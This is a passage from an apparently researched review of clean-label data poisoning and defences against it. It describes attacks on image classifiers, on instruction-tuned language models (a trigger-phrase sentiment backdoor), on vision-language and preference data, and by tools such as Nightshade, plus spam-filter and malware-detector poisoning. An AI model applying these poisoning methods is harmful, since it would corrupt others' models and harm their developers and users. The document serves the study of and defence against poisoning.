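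This agrees with the theoretical result that an attacker can most easily cause errors on inputs the learner already sometimes gets wrong. Some of the easiest targets barely needed an attack, since the clean model already gave the attacker's label in about one in eight of the combinations that Xu and colleagues examined across all ten classes. They removed these combinations from a later, finer comparison but apparently not from this one. The pattern did not appear on TinyImageNet, which they attribute to the small number of images in each class.

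The choice of target matters more when the attacker uses less poison. At a poison fraction of 1%, the attack succeeded on more than 95% of both the reliably recognised dogs and the others. At 0.1%, it succeeded on 26% of the reliably recognised dogs and 66% of the others. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified can't choose an easy one, so the average success rate over random targets may be a poor guide to that attacker's chances.

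### New views of the target

The flipped-target test roughly approximated seeing a target from a new angle, and its results suggested that the early attacks would often fail against physical objects. Aghakhani and colleagues had already reduced this problem by targeting several photographs of a car.

Chen and colleagues studied the question more thoroughly. Their attacker had some photographs of a car and altered 1% of CIFAR-10. The researchers then tested the trained model on other photographs of the same car. In a harder version, they replaced the car with a species of bird, so the test photographs showed different birds from the attacker's photographs.

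| Attack on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch | New views of the same car | Other birds of the same species |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision with several targets | 28% | 15% |
| Gradient matching, direction only | 82% | 60% |
| Gradient matching, direction and length | 90% | 71% |

The attack also worked on network designs the attacker had not used. Poison prepared on VGG11 made three other networks misclassify new views of the car 61–80% of the time. In a separate test, a poison fraction of 0.2% was enough for what Chen and colleagues call acceptable performance.

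These results show that a poisoned model can misclassify more than one exact photograph, though the conditions helped the attacker. Pixel values could change by up to 16, twice the benchmark's limit, and the attack worked acceptably only when changes of at least 8 were allowed. The researchers chose the 20 bird species that a clean model classified best. They also shrank every photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, which probably makes different views look more alike than they would at full size.

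The same experiments complicate the benchmark's finding about augmentation, because success seems to depend less on augmentation itself than on whether the attacker correctly predicts the victim's use of it. The 90% success rate was for an attacker who prepared for augmentation and a victim who used it. The rate fell to 34% when the attacker prepared for augmentation but the victim didn't use it, and was 79% when neither used it.

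Simple image processing was a much better defence. Heavy JPEG compression, at quality 10, reduced the attack's success to 0.07% but also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 84%. Storing each colour value with only two bits reduced success to 2.5% and accuracy to 89%. A very slight blur had no effect. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who expected the compression and optimised the poison to survive it.

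### Filtering by nearest neighbours

Developers can also try to find poisoned images and remove them before training. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this using the mismatch that feature collision creates between an image's label and its learned features. For each training image, the program finds the k images with the most similar learned features. It discards the training image if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours.

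The defence can miss poisons if k is too small. Suppose an attacker plants 50 poisoned frogs around one aeroplane. If k is 49, a poison's nearest neighbours could all be other poisons, whose "frog" labels would make it look normal. If k is 101, at most 49 of the neighbours are poisons, and the remaining 52 should mostly be aeroplanes. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend making k more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number but can choose a comfortably large k.

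With k set to 5,000, the number of images in each CIFAR-10 class, the program removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. None of the attacks then succeeded. Against the convex polytope attack, it removed nearly all the poisons and 4.3% of the clean images.

The defence did much worse against newer attacks. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) tested it on poison that had always worked against an undefended model. After filtering, feature collision still succeeded 8% of the time, gradient matching 48% and bullseye polytope 66%. Gradient matching isn't explicitly designed to give the poison the target's learned features, so a filter that relies on that similarity can easily miss the poison.

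The amount of poison may explain much of the failure against bullseye polytope. The poison made up 14% of a training set of 500 images, or about 70 images. Peri and colleagues' rule would put k above 140, but the target's class had only 50 images to outvote the poison. De Gaspari and colleagues found the filter generally effective when there was less poison. An attacker who controls 14% of such a small dataset can defeat the vote without any special effort to evade it.

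De Gaspari and colleagues proposed a different filter, which compares images at many layers of the network instead of only near the end. At each layer it records the average and variance of the network's internal values. It discards an image if the class it most resembles overall doesn't match its label. With the filter, the three attacks succeeded only 3–4% of the time on average, and accuracy hardly changed. The filter needs an already trained feature extractor, so it works only for transfer learning. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the feature extractor, but used the standard attacks without adapting them to evade the filter.

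Another defence, EPIC, drops images during training if their gradients are isolated from those of other images. It stopped every attack in the main tests by De Gaspari and colleagues, but even the mildest settings they tried cut accuracy from 89% to between 70% and 74%. Few developers would accept that loss to prevent an error on a single image.

### Cleaning against verified examples

Many defences compare the training data with a set of examples that the defender trusts. Zeng and colleagues showed that these defences can fail when a few of the trusted examples are poisoned. One detector caught almost all the poisoned images when it had 100 clean examples for reference, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors had held the attack's success rate to 13%, but the rate rose to 82% when eight of its 1,000 trusted images were poisoned.

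People miss so much clean-label poison that a large trusted set is likely to contain some. Zeng and colleagues therefore designed Meta-Sift to select a small clean subset automatically. It searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, on the theory that poison follows different patterns from clean data.

Han and colleagues took another approach. Their defence, SAGE, uses a very small set of verified examples that includes some confirmed poison. In the main tests it had 22 examples, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. SAGE estimates the probability that a training image i is poisoned from its similarity to the verified images:

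$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

G is the verified set, and g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The similarity s_ij compares the features that a network trained on a separate dataset extracts from the two images. τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, each poison counts about 55 times as much as a clean example, and the estimate is 0.85. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.6, the estimate is 0.21 and the image stays.

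On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons from feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, and no attack then succeeded more than 5% of the time. It removed at most 2% of the training set, although between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. The results for gradient matching, with pixel changes of up to 16, show how the defences compare:

| Defence | Images removed, out of 50,000 | Poisons removed, out of 500 | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
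|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

The success rates in this table need some caution. Deep k-NN, the nearest-neighbour filter, removed less than half a percent of the training images, which should not cost almost five percentage points of accuracy. The researchers may have trained the defended models somewhat differently from the undefended one, and that difference may also have weakened the attack. The number of poisons removed is better evidence here, and by that measure SAGE is far ahead. (The comparison is a little unfair to Meta-Sift, which Han and colleagues used in reverse, discarding the 1,000 images that it ranked as least clean.)

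SAGE was less effective in harder tests. On TinyImageNet, it found about half of the poisoned examples from the bullseye polytope attack and reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

SAGE's network takes about half an hour to train, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes. Finding the two confirmed poisons takes more effort. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who picks images at random will look at about 200 on average before coming across two poisons, and must also recognise them. An inspector who missed 86% of poisons, as the annotators did, would need to look at about 1,400. Han and colleagues suggest that experts could verify examples while investigating an incident, but this would help only once someone suspected an attack.

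SAGE also assumes that the verified examples were correctly identified as clean or poisoned, and that the unknown poisons resemble the known ones. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poison is mistakenly verified as clean or when an attacker adapts to the defence. They suggest that an adaptive attacker could make the poisons more varied, so that finding two would reveal less about the rest, though each poison might then do less harm.

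### Training on separate partitions

Other researchers have looked for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies the same kind of vote that Blum and colleagues analysed to real image classifiers, training one model on each separate part of the training data.

Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the training data, vote on a picture, with 60 for "ship" and 40 for "frog". An added poison lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nine poisons could at most change the result to 51 to 49, and "ship" would still win. The defender can therefore certify that adding nine images would not change this answer, however the attacker designs or labels them.

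The guarantee holds even against attackers who know everything about the defence, so it doesn't need to be tested against adaptive attackers. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone doesn't cause models trained on clean data to misclassify inputs.

The vote is guaranteed to withstand only a small number of poisons, however. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added poisons on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Altering an existing image counts as removing one and adding another, and the two may fall in different parts, so a guarantee against nine additions covers only four alterations. The attacks in the 2021 benchmark altered 500 images, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, though the vote might still stop them.

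Splitting the training data into more parts means the vote can tolerate more poisoned examples, but each model has less data and is less accurate. Finite Aggregation, the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, gets stronger guarantees by splitting the data into smaller pieces and using each piece in several models.

Defences may have little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a good prediction takes n clean examples and the training set has N, the best possible defence can withstand a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. Partitioning already comes within a constant factor of this limit when it uses the most data-efficient training method, because it can build about N/n good models and an attacker has to spoil a large share of them. If the conjecture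 is right, the main way to get stronger guarantees is to find methods that learn from fewer examples.

### Exact certification

The vote changes how the developer trains the model. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead calculate the most damage an attacker could do to an ordinary training run. They write the whole process as a single optimisation problem. The unknowns include the altered training data, the model's parameters after every step and the final predictions, and the constraints make each step follow from the one before.

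A general-purpose solver then searches for the most damaging attack. Each solution it finds is a working attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. The solver also calculates an upper limit on the damage from any permitted attack, and gradually lowers it. When this limit equals the damage from the worst attack found, the worst case is known exactly. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid guarantee, though a weaker one.

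So far, solvers can prove which attack is worst only for tiny models. Sosnin and colleagues used linear models and datasets of 80 to 320 training examples, and gave the solver an hour for each problem. On a synthetic set of 100 points, it could prove which attack was worst only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. Earlier methods that calculate looser limits gave no guarantees on these datasets.

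The formulation covers clean-label attacks if the permitted label change is set to zero. But the attacks that Sosnin and colleagues report either changed only labels or could replace whole examples, so there is no exact result yet for an attacker who can change only the inputs. The guarantee also applies to a single training run, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples. It allows for an attacker who knows both, but a developer who retrains with a different random seed has to solve the problem again.

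## Experiments on generative models and on images altered by their owners

The experiments so far mostly concern classifiers, where each training example has a label from a short list. Training data for generative models, which produce text or images, often has no such labels. Another part of the data serves the same purpose, and whether an attacker can be limited to changing only the inputs depends on who supplies that part.

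### What takes the place of a label

| Training data | What acts as the label | Who supplies it | Is "inputs only" a real restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with text | The caption | The person who posted the picture, or a captioning program | Only if the poster's own caption doesn't reach the model |
| Instructions with responses | The response | A contributor, a hired writer or another model | Only if someone else writes or checks the response |
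| Preference data | A rater's choice between two outputs | Usually a hired rater | Yes, although the attacker may choose what the rater compares |
| Pretraining text | The next word | Whoever wrote the text | No |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it. In "the cat sat", "cat" is the correct answer after "the" and then becomes part of the input for predicting "sat". Anyone who writes a web page therefore writes both the inputs and the labels. In a 2025 study of how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute put together each entire document from some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, which served as the label.

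Captions used to be almost as easy to control as pictures. Developers of image generators took them from the web page, often from a picture's alt-text, so whoever posted the picture also wrote its label. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 13 image generators. Three had no useful documentation. Of the other ten, every model from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards used captions written by a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. The vision-language model replaces a false caption with a correct one, so a poster who wants to mislead these image generators has to do it through the picture.

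Changing only the picture can still produce a false pair if the developer keeps the old caption. *LAION-400M*, a public collection, lists the web addresses of about 400 million pictures with a caption for each, and someone who gains control of an address can replace the picture. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tested this on local copies of the data with an attacker who could not control the captions. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. This attacker fits Razmi and Xiong's definition, but the attack isn't necessarily clean-label because the new picture may not match its caption.

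Researchers also use "clean-label" for attacks that change the label. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attacker who takes an ordinary instruction, has a language model answer it while mentioning McDonald's, and adds the instruction and the slanted answer to the training data. The paper calls this clean-label because the answer is fluent and responds to the question. But the attacker changes the response and leaves the input alone, which is the reverse of a semi-optimal attack. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) uses the term "benign-label" for attacks that replace the original output with a harmless-looking one.

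### Correct and false responses in instruction data

In instruction tuning, a developer trains a language model further on instructions paired with good responses. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) compared poisoned examples that had correct responses with ones that had false responses. In both cases, the attacker wanted the model to classify any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive, even an insult or a threat.

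An attacker who controls the responses can take hostile texts about James Bond and label them positive. An attacker limited to correct responses needs texts that really are positive, and most of these teach the model little because it already classifies them correctly. To find more useful ones, Wan and colleagues considered a simple model that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If the total score is s and the trigger phrase appears x_T times, a positive example raises the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to

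$$\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

A gushing review that mentions James Bond once and scores 3 gives a push of about 0.05, while a grudging one that mentions him twice and scores −1 gives 1.46, about 30 times as much. The best poison is therefore text that is truly positive, looks negative to a model and repeats the trigger. Wan and colleagues took existing texts, replaced people's names with the trigger, and used another language model to find suitable examples, such as a review that calls the characters "a bit bland" but says James Bond saved the film.

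The models were trained on about 5,000 examples and tested on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the model misclassified 55.6% of negative texts containing the trigger when the responses in those examples were correct, and 92.8% when they were false. With correct responses, the rate rose to 71.6% for 200 poisoned examples and 77.6% for 400, still below the rate for 100 examples with false responses.

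Wan and colleagues argue that poison with correct responses would work even if the victim supplied the labels. This is plausible, but their ranking turned up many mislabelled examples, which they had to remove by hand. The examples they kept were often only slightly positive. Independent labellers might well call some of these negative, and training on them would then work against the attacker.

Changes to text are also harder to hide than changes to images, because people can overlook a small difference in pixels but see every word of a sentence they read. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) says the main difficulty is inserting a trigger that suits the text without distorting its meaning. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) adds that, as with images, the model hardly needs a trigger when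 the rest of the input already fits the label.

### Keeping the captions in vision-language data

In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that describes pictures or answers questions about them. The backdoor makes the model call people dogs whenever a picture contains a faint trigger pattern. The attacker changes only the training pictures and keeps the correct text that came with them, yet the attack was nearly as effective as earlier ones that used false text.

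The attack builds on the hidden-trigger idea from image classifiers, in which ordinary-looking pictures take on the learned features of pictures with the trigger. Guo and colleagues make the poison with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step the generator computes a score, s, which gives the direction that makes the picture more natural. The attacker adds two further pushes:

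$$s' = s + \lambda_I \nabla S_I + \lambda_T \nabla S_T$$

S_I measures how closely the picture's features match those of a picture with the trigger, and S_T measures how closely they match a text describing that picture. The λs set the weight of each term. The attacker computes both similarities with CLIP, a public model, so doesn't need the victim's model. The generator then replaces only the most important region of the original picture.

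Guo and colleagues tested the attack on four models, with poison making up 5% of the training data.

| Attack | Success when describing pictures | Success when answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, text unchanged | 84–88% | 84–86% |
| Five earlier clean-label attacks | 7–15% | 5–14% |
| Four attacks that change the text | 88–95% | 88–94% |

The earlier clean-label attacks were at a disadvantage because they were designed for picture or video classifiers, which need much less detail than a caption. With 2% poison instead of 5%, the new attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

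The attacker leaves the captions correct only to avoid suspicion. The threat model does not require it, because the attacker assembles the whole dataset, publishes it for others to download, and could rewrite any caption in it. An attacker who could not change the captions might also struggle to supply 5% of the pictures.

*Shadowcast* (2024) describes a related attack in which the attacker writes new text that matches each picture and emphasises a chosen idea. The pair would look correct to a person, but Guo and colleagues count this as a label-changing attack because the text is new. Whether an attack changes the text may also affect how well defences work. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) detected backdoored vision-language models with more than 90% accuracy by adding noise to pictures and checking whether a model kept naming the same absent object. They concentrated on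 attacks that change the text, so the figure may not apply to attacks that leave it unchanged.

### Letting honest raters choose the poison

Many developers also train models on people's preferences. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For a prompt p, a preferred picture x_w and a rejected picture x_l, the reward model r minimises

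$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)$$

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Which picture counts as x_w is the label, and the rater decides it.

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who submits pairs of pictures for rating but can't influence the raters. Suppose the attacker wants an image generator to draw bald men whenever someone asks for a CEO. The attacker makes a good picture of a CEO with hair, alters its pixels slightly until its learned features resemble those of a bald CEO, and pairs it with a poorer picture of a CEO with hair. An honest rater picks the better picture, and the reward model learns to associate CEOs with features of baldness.

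The attacker can't set the preference label but can make it easy to predict by supplying both pictures in the pair. In a blind test with 120 pairs and three raters per pair, the raters preferred the altered picture in 110. When the better picture openly showed the attacker's concept, they preferred it in only 85. They flagged one of the altered pictures as odd. Duan and colleagues call this evidence limited because the test was small, but it directly addresses whether honest labellers give the label an attack needs. Most of the image-classifier experiments lack such evidence.

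The attack worked for most goals when poison made up 2% of the preference data and pixel values changed by at most 8. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of CEO pictures showing a bald person rose from 9% to 92% under one training method and to 65% under another. Across two generators, two training methods and six goals, the attacker's concept appeared in 41–97% of pictures, with one exception. Stable Diffusion 3.5 almost never drew cats in a flat cartoon style before the attack, and did so in at most 16% of pictures afterwards.

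This attacker cannot control the labels but has other advantages. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which image encoder (the network that computes the learned features) the victim uses, which is reasonable when a developer builds on a public encoder such as CLIP. They also assume that the attacker can get pairs into the rating process. This assumption is harder to judge, since developers often generate the pictures for rating themselves. Some developers also use a model instead of people to rate the pictures, and Duan and colleagues did not test whether a model would choose the altered picture.

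### Fooling the program that writes the captions

When a program captions the training images automatically, an attacker can target that program instead of the model in training. Wu and colleagues do this with feature collision. They alter a picture of a statue, for example, until the program's learned features for it resemble those for a picture of a cat, and the program then writes a caption about a cat. An image generator trained on enough of these image-caption pairs draws statues when someone asks for a cat.

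With pixel changes of at most 16, the attack succeeded against three public captioning programs 71–73% of the time on one image collection and 89–93% on another. It also succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft whose workings the attacker couldn't see.

In most tests, the resulting pairs were at least as harmful as pictures with false captions added by hand. After fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the requested thing in 88–98% of pictures, compared with about 9% for a clean model. But poison made up a quarter of the 12,500 training pairs, because Wu and colleagues attacked 25 concepts at once with 125 pictures each. When they trained a smaller generator from scratch, poisoning 2.5% of the data was enough for 97% success. These tests used only pictures that had already fooled the captioning program, so a real attacker would have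 to submit more to allow for those that received correct captions.

Ordinary image processing stopped most of the altered pictures from misleading the program, but Wu and colleagues could adapt the attack to work despite basic versions of this processing. A stronger cleaning method worked better but led to poorer captions. Replacing human labels with automatic ones blocks the simplest attack but still allows this one, because a developer with millions of pictures can't have people check every caption.

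### Unlearnable examples

Some people alter their own pictures before publishing them because they don't want developers to train models on the pictures or imitate their style. They use the same techniques as attackers. These owners fit the semi-optimal threat model unusually well because they have complete control over the pictures but often little control over how a developer labels them.

Hanxun Huang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues introduced one approach in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). They look for small changes that make each picture too easy to learn from:

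$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i,\, \theta)$$

Both minimisations reduce the training loss. Suppose all of Ann's photographs carry faint stripes and all of Ben's carry faint dots. A face-recognition model trained on them can tell the two people apart by the patterns and learns little about their faces, so it fails on an unaltered photograph of either. This is the opposite of the label-consistent backdoor, which makes pictures harder to recognise so that the network relies on the trigger.

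Altering every training picture in CIFAR-10 cut a network's accuracy on clean pictures from about 95% to about 20%. But when a fifth of the pictures stayed unaltered, the network did about as well as one trained on that fifth alone. If Ann's friends have posted unaltered photographs of her, a model can learn her face from those. Liu, Zhao and Larson showed in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) that a developer can recover much of the lost accuracy by compressing the pictures or converting them to greyscale.

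### Glaze and Nightshade

The best-known tools for image owners are Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from a team at the University of Chicago. According to VentureBeat, the team designed Glaze as a defence and Nightshade as "an offensive tool".

Glaze is a tool for artists who don't want others to copy their style. An imitator typically fine-tunes an image generator on a few of an artist's works. Glaze first makes a version of each work in a quite different style, then slightly changes the original so that the features a model extracts from it resemble those of the restyled version. A model fine-tuned on the changed works therefore learns the wrong style. Glaze's developers reported that, in tests judged by artists, it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried countermeasures.

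An artist who uses Glaze can achieve a high poison fraction because an imitator wants that artist's pictures in particular. If the artist has altered all of their online work, all of the imitator's training pictures will be altered. An established artist will usually have years of unaltered work in circulation, which weakens the protection.

Nightshade is designed to change what a model draws for a particular word. The owner of a dog picture might alter it so that its learned features resemble a cat's, while the picture still looks like a dog and keeps its dog caption. A model trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when someone asks for a dog. Scientific American describes both tools as making unrelated concepts seem close together in a model's internal map.

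One owner has only a tiny share of a large model's training data, but the attack depends on the owner's share of the pictures associated with one word, which is much larger. In the Nightshade team's first tests, corrupting a concept took 500–1,000 plainly mislabelled pictures. With optimised pictures, the team reported success against the generator SDXL with fewer than 100. When Duan and colleagues compared Nightshade with their own attack, Nightshade made two fine-tuned generators add the chosen concept to 44–94% of pictures, depending on the goal.

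In these tests, the experimenter chose the training data, but an owner doesn't know which model will train on a picture. Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's developers, say that correctly captioned poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on others. Success also depends on many people choosing the same word and the same false concept, or on one person publishing many pictures of the same thing.

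The owner may have some influence over the caption. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells users to pick one word for the main subject, such as "girl" for a photograph of a girl in a forest, and to put it in the alt-text, the caption or nearby text. If the developer replaces that text with automatic captions, a false caption would be lost, but Nightshade should still work because the captioning program also recognizes the girl.

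Glaze mainly affects a model trained to copy the artist. Nightshade, by contrast, would spoil a large model's results for everyone who used it if enough altered pictures reached the model, including people who had no part in collecting the pictures. An owner might regard Nightshade as a fair deterrent because a developer can avoid the effect entirely by leaving these pictures out of the training data.

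### How long the protection lasts

Users downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, and by 2025 they had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze several million times in total. These figures don't show how many altered pictures are online or how many of those pictures developers have used for training. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the artist Autumn Beverly stopped posting her work online after finding that someone had scraped it without her consent, and that Glaze and Nightshade made her comfortable sharing it again.

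In an interview with Shawn Shan, the lead student author of the Nightshade paper, Keegan (2023) raised the possibility of an arms race between artists and developers. Researchers have since shown that developers can respond in several ways. Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that an imitator with no knowledge of how the protection works could defeat Glaze and similar tools with ordinary software, for example by adding noise to a picture and then enlarging and sharpening it.

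*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to reconstruct the change that Nightshade made to a picture, so that a developer can subtract it. Anyone can run Nightshade, so the researchers could produce as many training pairs of altered and unaltered pictures as they needed. The network detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy, and the method also worked against other tools, including Glaze.

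Owners are at a disadvantage because they have to act first. Once a picture is online, anyone can save it and wait for a better way to remove the change, and a later version of Glaze doesn't protect copies people have already saved. An attacker with a single target has an easier task because the poison only has to work once.

Owners who only want developers not to train on their work still succeed if a developer detects the altered pictures and throws them out. They fail if the developer removes the alterations and trains on the pictures anyway.

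## Experiments on spam, malware and unlabelled data, where others assign the labels

Like image owners, people who send email or upload files to virus-scanning services control the inputs but not the labels. Many spam filters and malware detectors also retrain regularly on what strangers send them, so these systems fit the semi-optimal threat model better than most of the image classifiers.

### Teaching a spam filter to distrust ordinary words

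A statistical spam filter learns how often each word occurs in a user's spam and legitimate mail. Spammers often pad their messages with innocent words to get past it. Boing Boing (2004) published a suggestion for using this padding to mistrain the filter. A spammer could put one chosen word into many messages. The recipients would correctly label the messages as spam, and their filters would learn to treat the word as a sign of spam. The filters might then block legitimate messages that contained it.

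Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested a broader version. They used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and added about 100 words to each spam message from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. A simple filter trained on this mail caught all the spam, slightly more than it did without the added words. But its precision, the share of blocked messages that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, so it wrongly blocked roughly 235 legitimate messages instead of 87. When the filter ignored uninformative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

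In this test every spam message carried the extra words, as if all spammers were cooperating. Stern and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the words make a spammer's own messages easier to catch, so a spammer who left them out would get more mail delivered than the others. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants to block other people's mail than for a spammer who wants to sell something. Stern and colleagues also expected filters already trained on a lot of clean mail to change slowly.

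In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the spam filter POPFile, ran two tests with the more usual aim of getting spam delivered, which he describes in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the messages got through. In the second, each message contained a remote image that let the sender detect whether it had arrived, and a second filter learned from the results which words helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this method had found a small set of words that could get a spam message through. The method fails if the email program doesn't load remote images. Neither test depended on corrupting the victim's training data.

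The 2006 article also describes an attack in which Graham-Cumming flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one meaningless random word. The filter estimated how typical a word was of spam from the share of spam messages containing it, so the flood made every real spam word look less typical. The filter labelled each message itself and retrained on those labels, which were correct for the flood messages. It took 341,700 flood messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that this kind of poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

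Some filters were much easier to poison. POPFile counted every repetition of a word within a message, and Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited this in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*. They padded three spam messages with the words "thanks", "next" and "end", repeated 1,000 times. POPFile let all three through, and the user corrected it by marking them as spam. POPFile had previously rated a short, friendly note containing those words as almost certainly legitimate, but after the correction it classified the note as spam.

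Guillion and Graham-Cumming chose the words to match that note. But they pointed out that a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could pick the same words by chance, since all three are common. A filter can prevent the attack by limiting how many times it counts a word in one message.

### Blocking mail with 1% of the training messages

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that users had downloaded more than 700,000 times. Their attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't choose the headers, and the victim always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. SpamBayes starts by giving each word w a raw spam score:

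$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here s_w is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and h_w is the share of legitimate training messages that do. SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines the most informative scores to classify the message as legitimate, spam or "unsure".

Suppose there are 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "scaffolding" appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, about 1% of the total, its score rises to 0.91. For a word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, the same attack raises the score only from 0.04 to 0.19. The attack therefore has the most effect on less common words, which are often good evidence that a message is legitimate.

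An attacker who doesn't know which words the victim's mail contains can put a whole dictionary into every message they send. Nelson and colleagues tried this on training sets of 10,000 messages from a public collection based on Enron's email. Poisoning 1% of the messages with a list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The researchers judged that the filter would then be useless to most users.

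The theorems about correctly labelled poison don't rule this out, because SpamBayes combines word counts and may misclassify messages it has trained on.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attacker's messages are very long. When the dictionary messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of the combined total. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the number of messages is easier to see than the number of words.

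A focused attack needs shorter messages because it aims to block one particular email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who tries to keep rival bids from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the rival companies, their products and their employees. In tests on 20 target emails, the attacker added 300 messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 messages and half the words guessed, it succeeded 32% of the time. A partial guess can work because the guessed words' scores rise a lot, while the other words' scores fall only slightly.

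Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if it causes too many extra mistakes on other mail. It caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because the damage appears only when the target email arrives. A second defence adjusted the filter's cut-offs to the training data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then classified almost all spam as "unsure".

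In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) compared the dictionary attack with the 2004 attack, which Mason had helped design. Mason had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since, and suggested limiting how many words a filter learns from one message. This limit would make the dictionary attack much less efficient but would do less to stop a focused attack, which needs only the words of one email.

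### Marking harmless files to hide later malware

Security companies train malware detectors on tens or hundreds of millions of files. Many of these files come from services where anyone can submit a file and a group of antivirus engines labels it. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, argue that an attacker poisoning this data has to use correct labels, because they can't control the engines.

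The attack is a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern to harmless files and submits them, and antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on these files learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker later puts the pattern into malware so that the detector lets it through.

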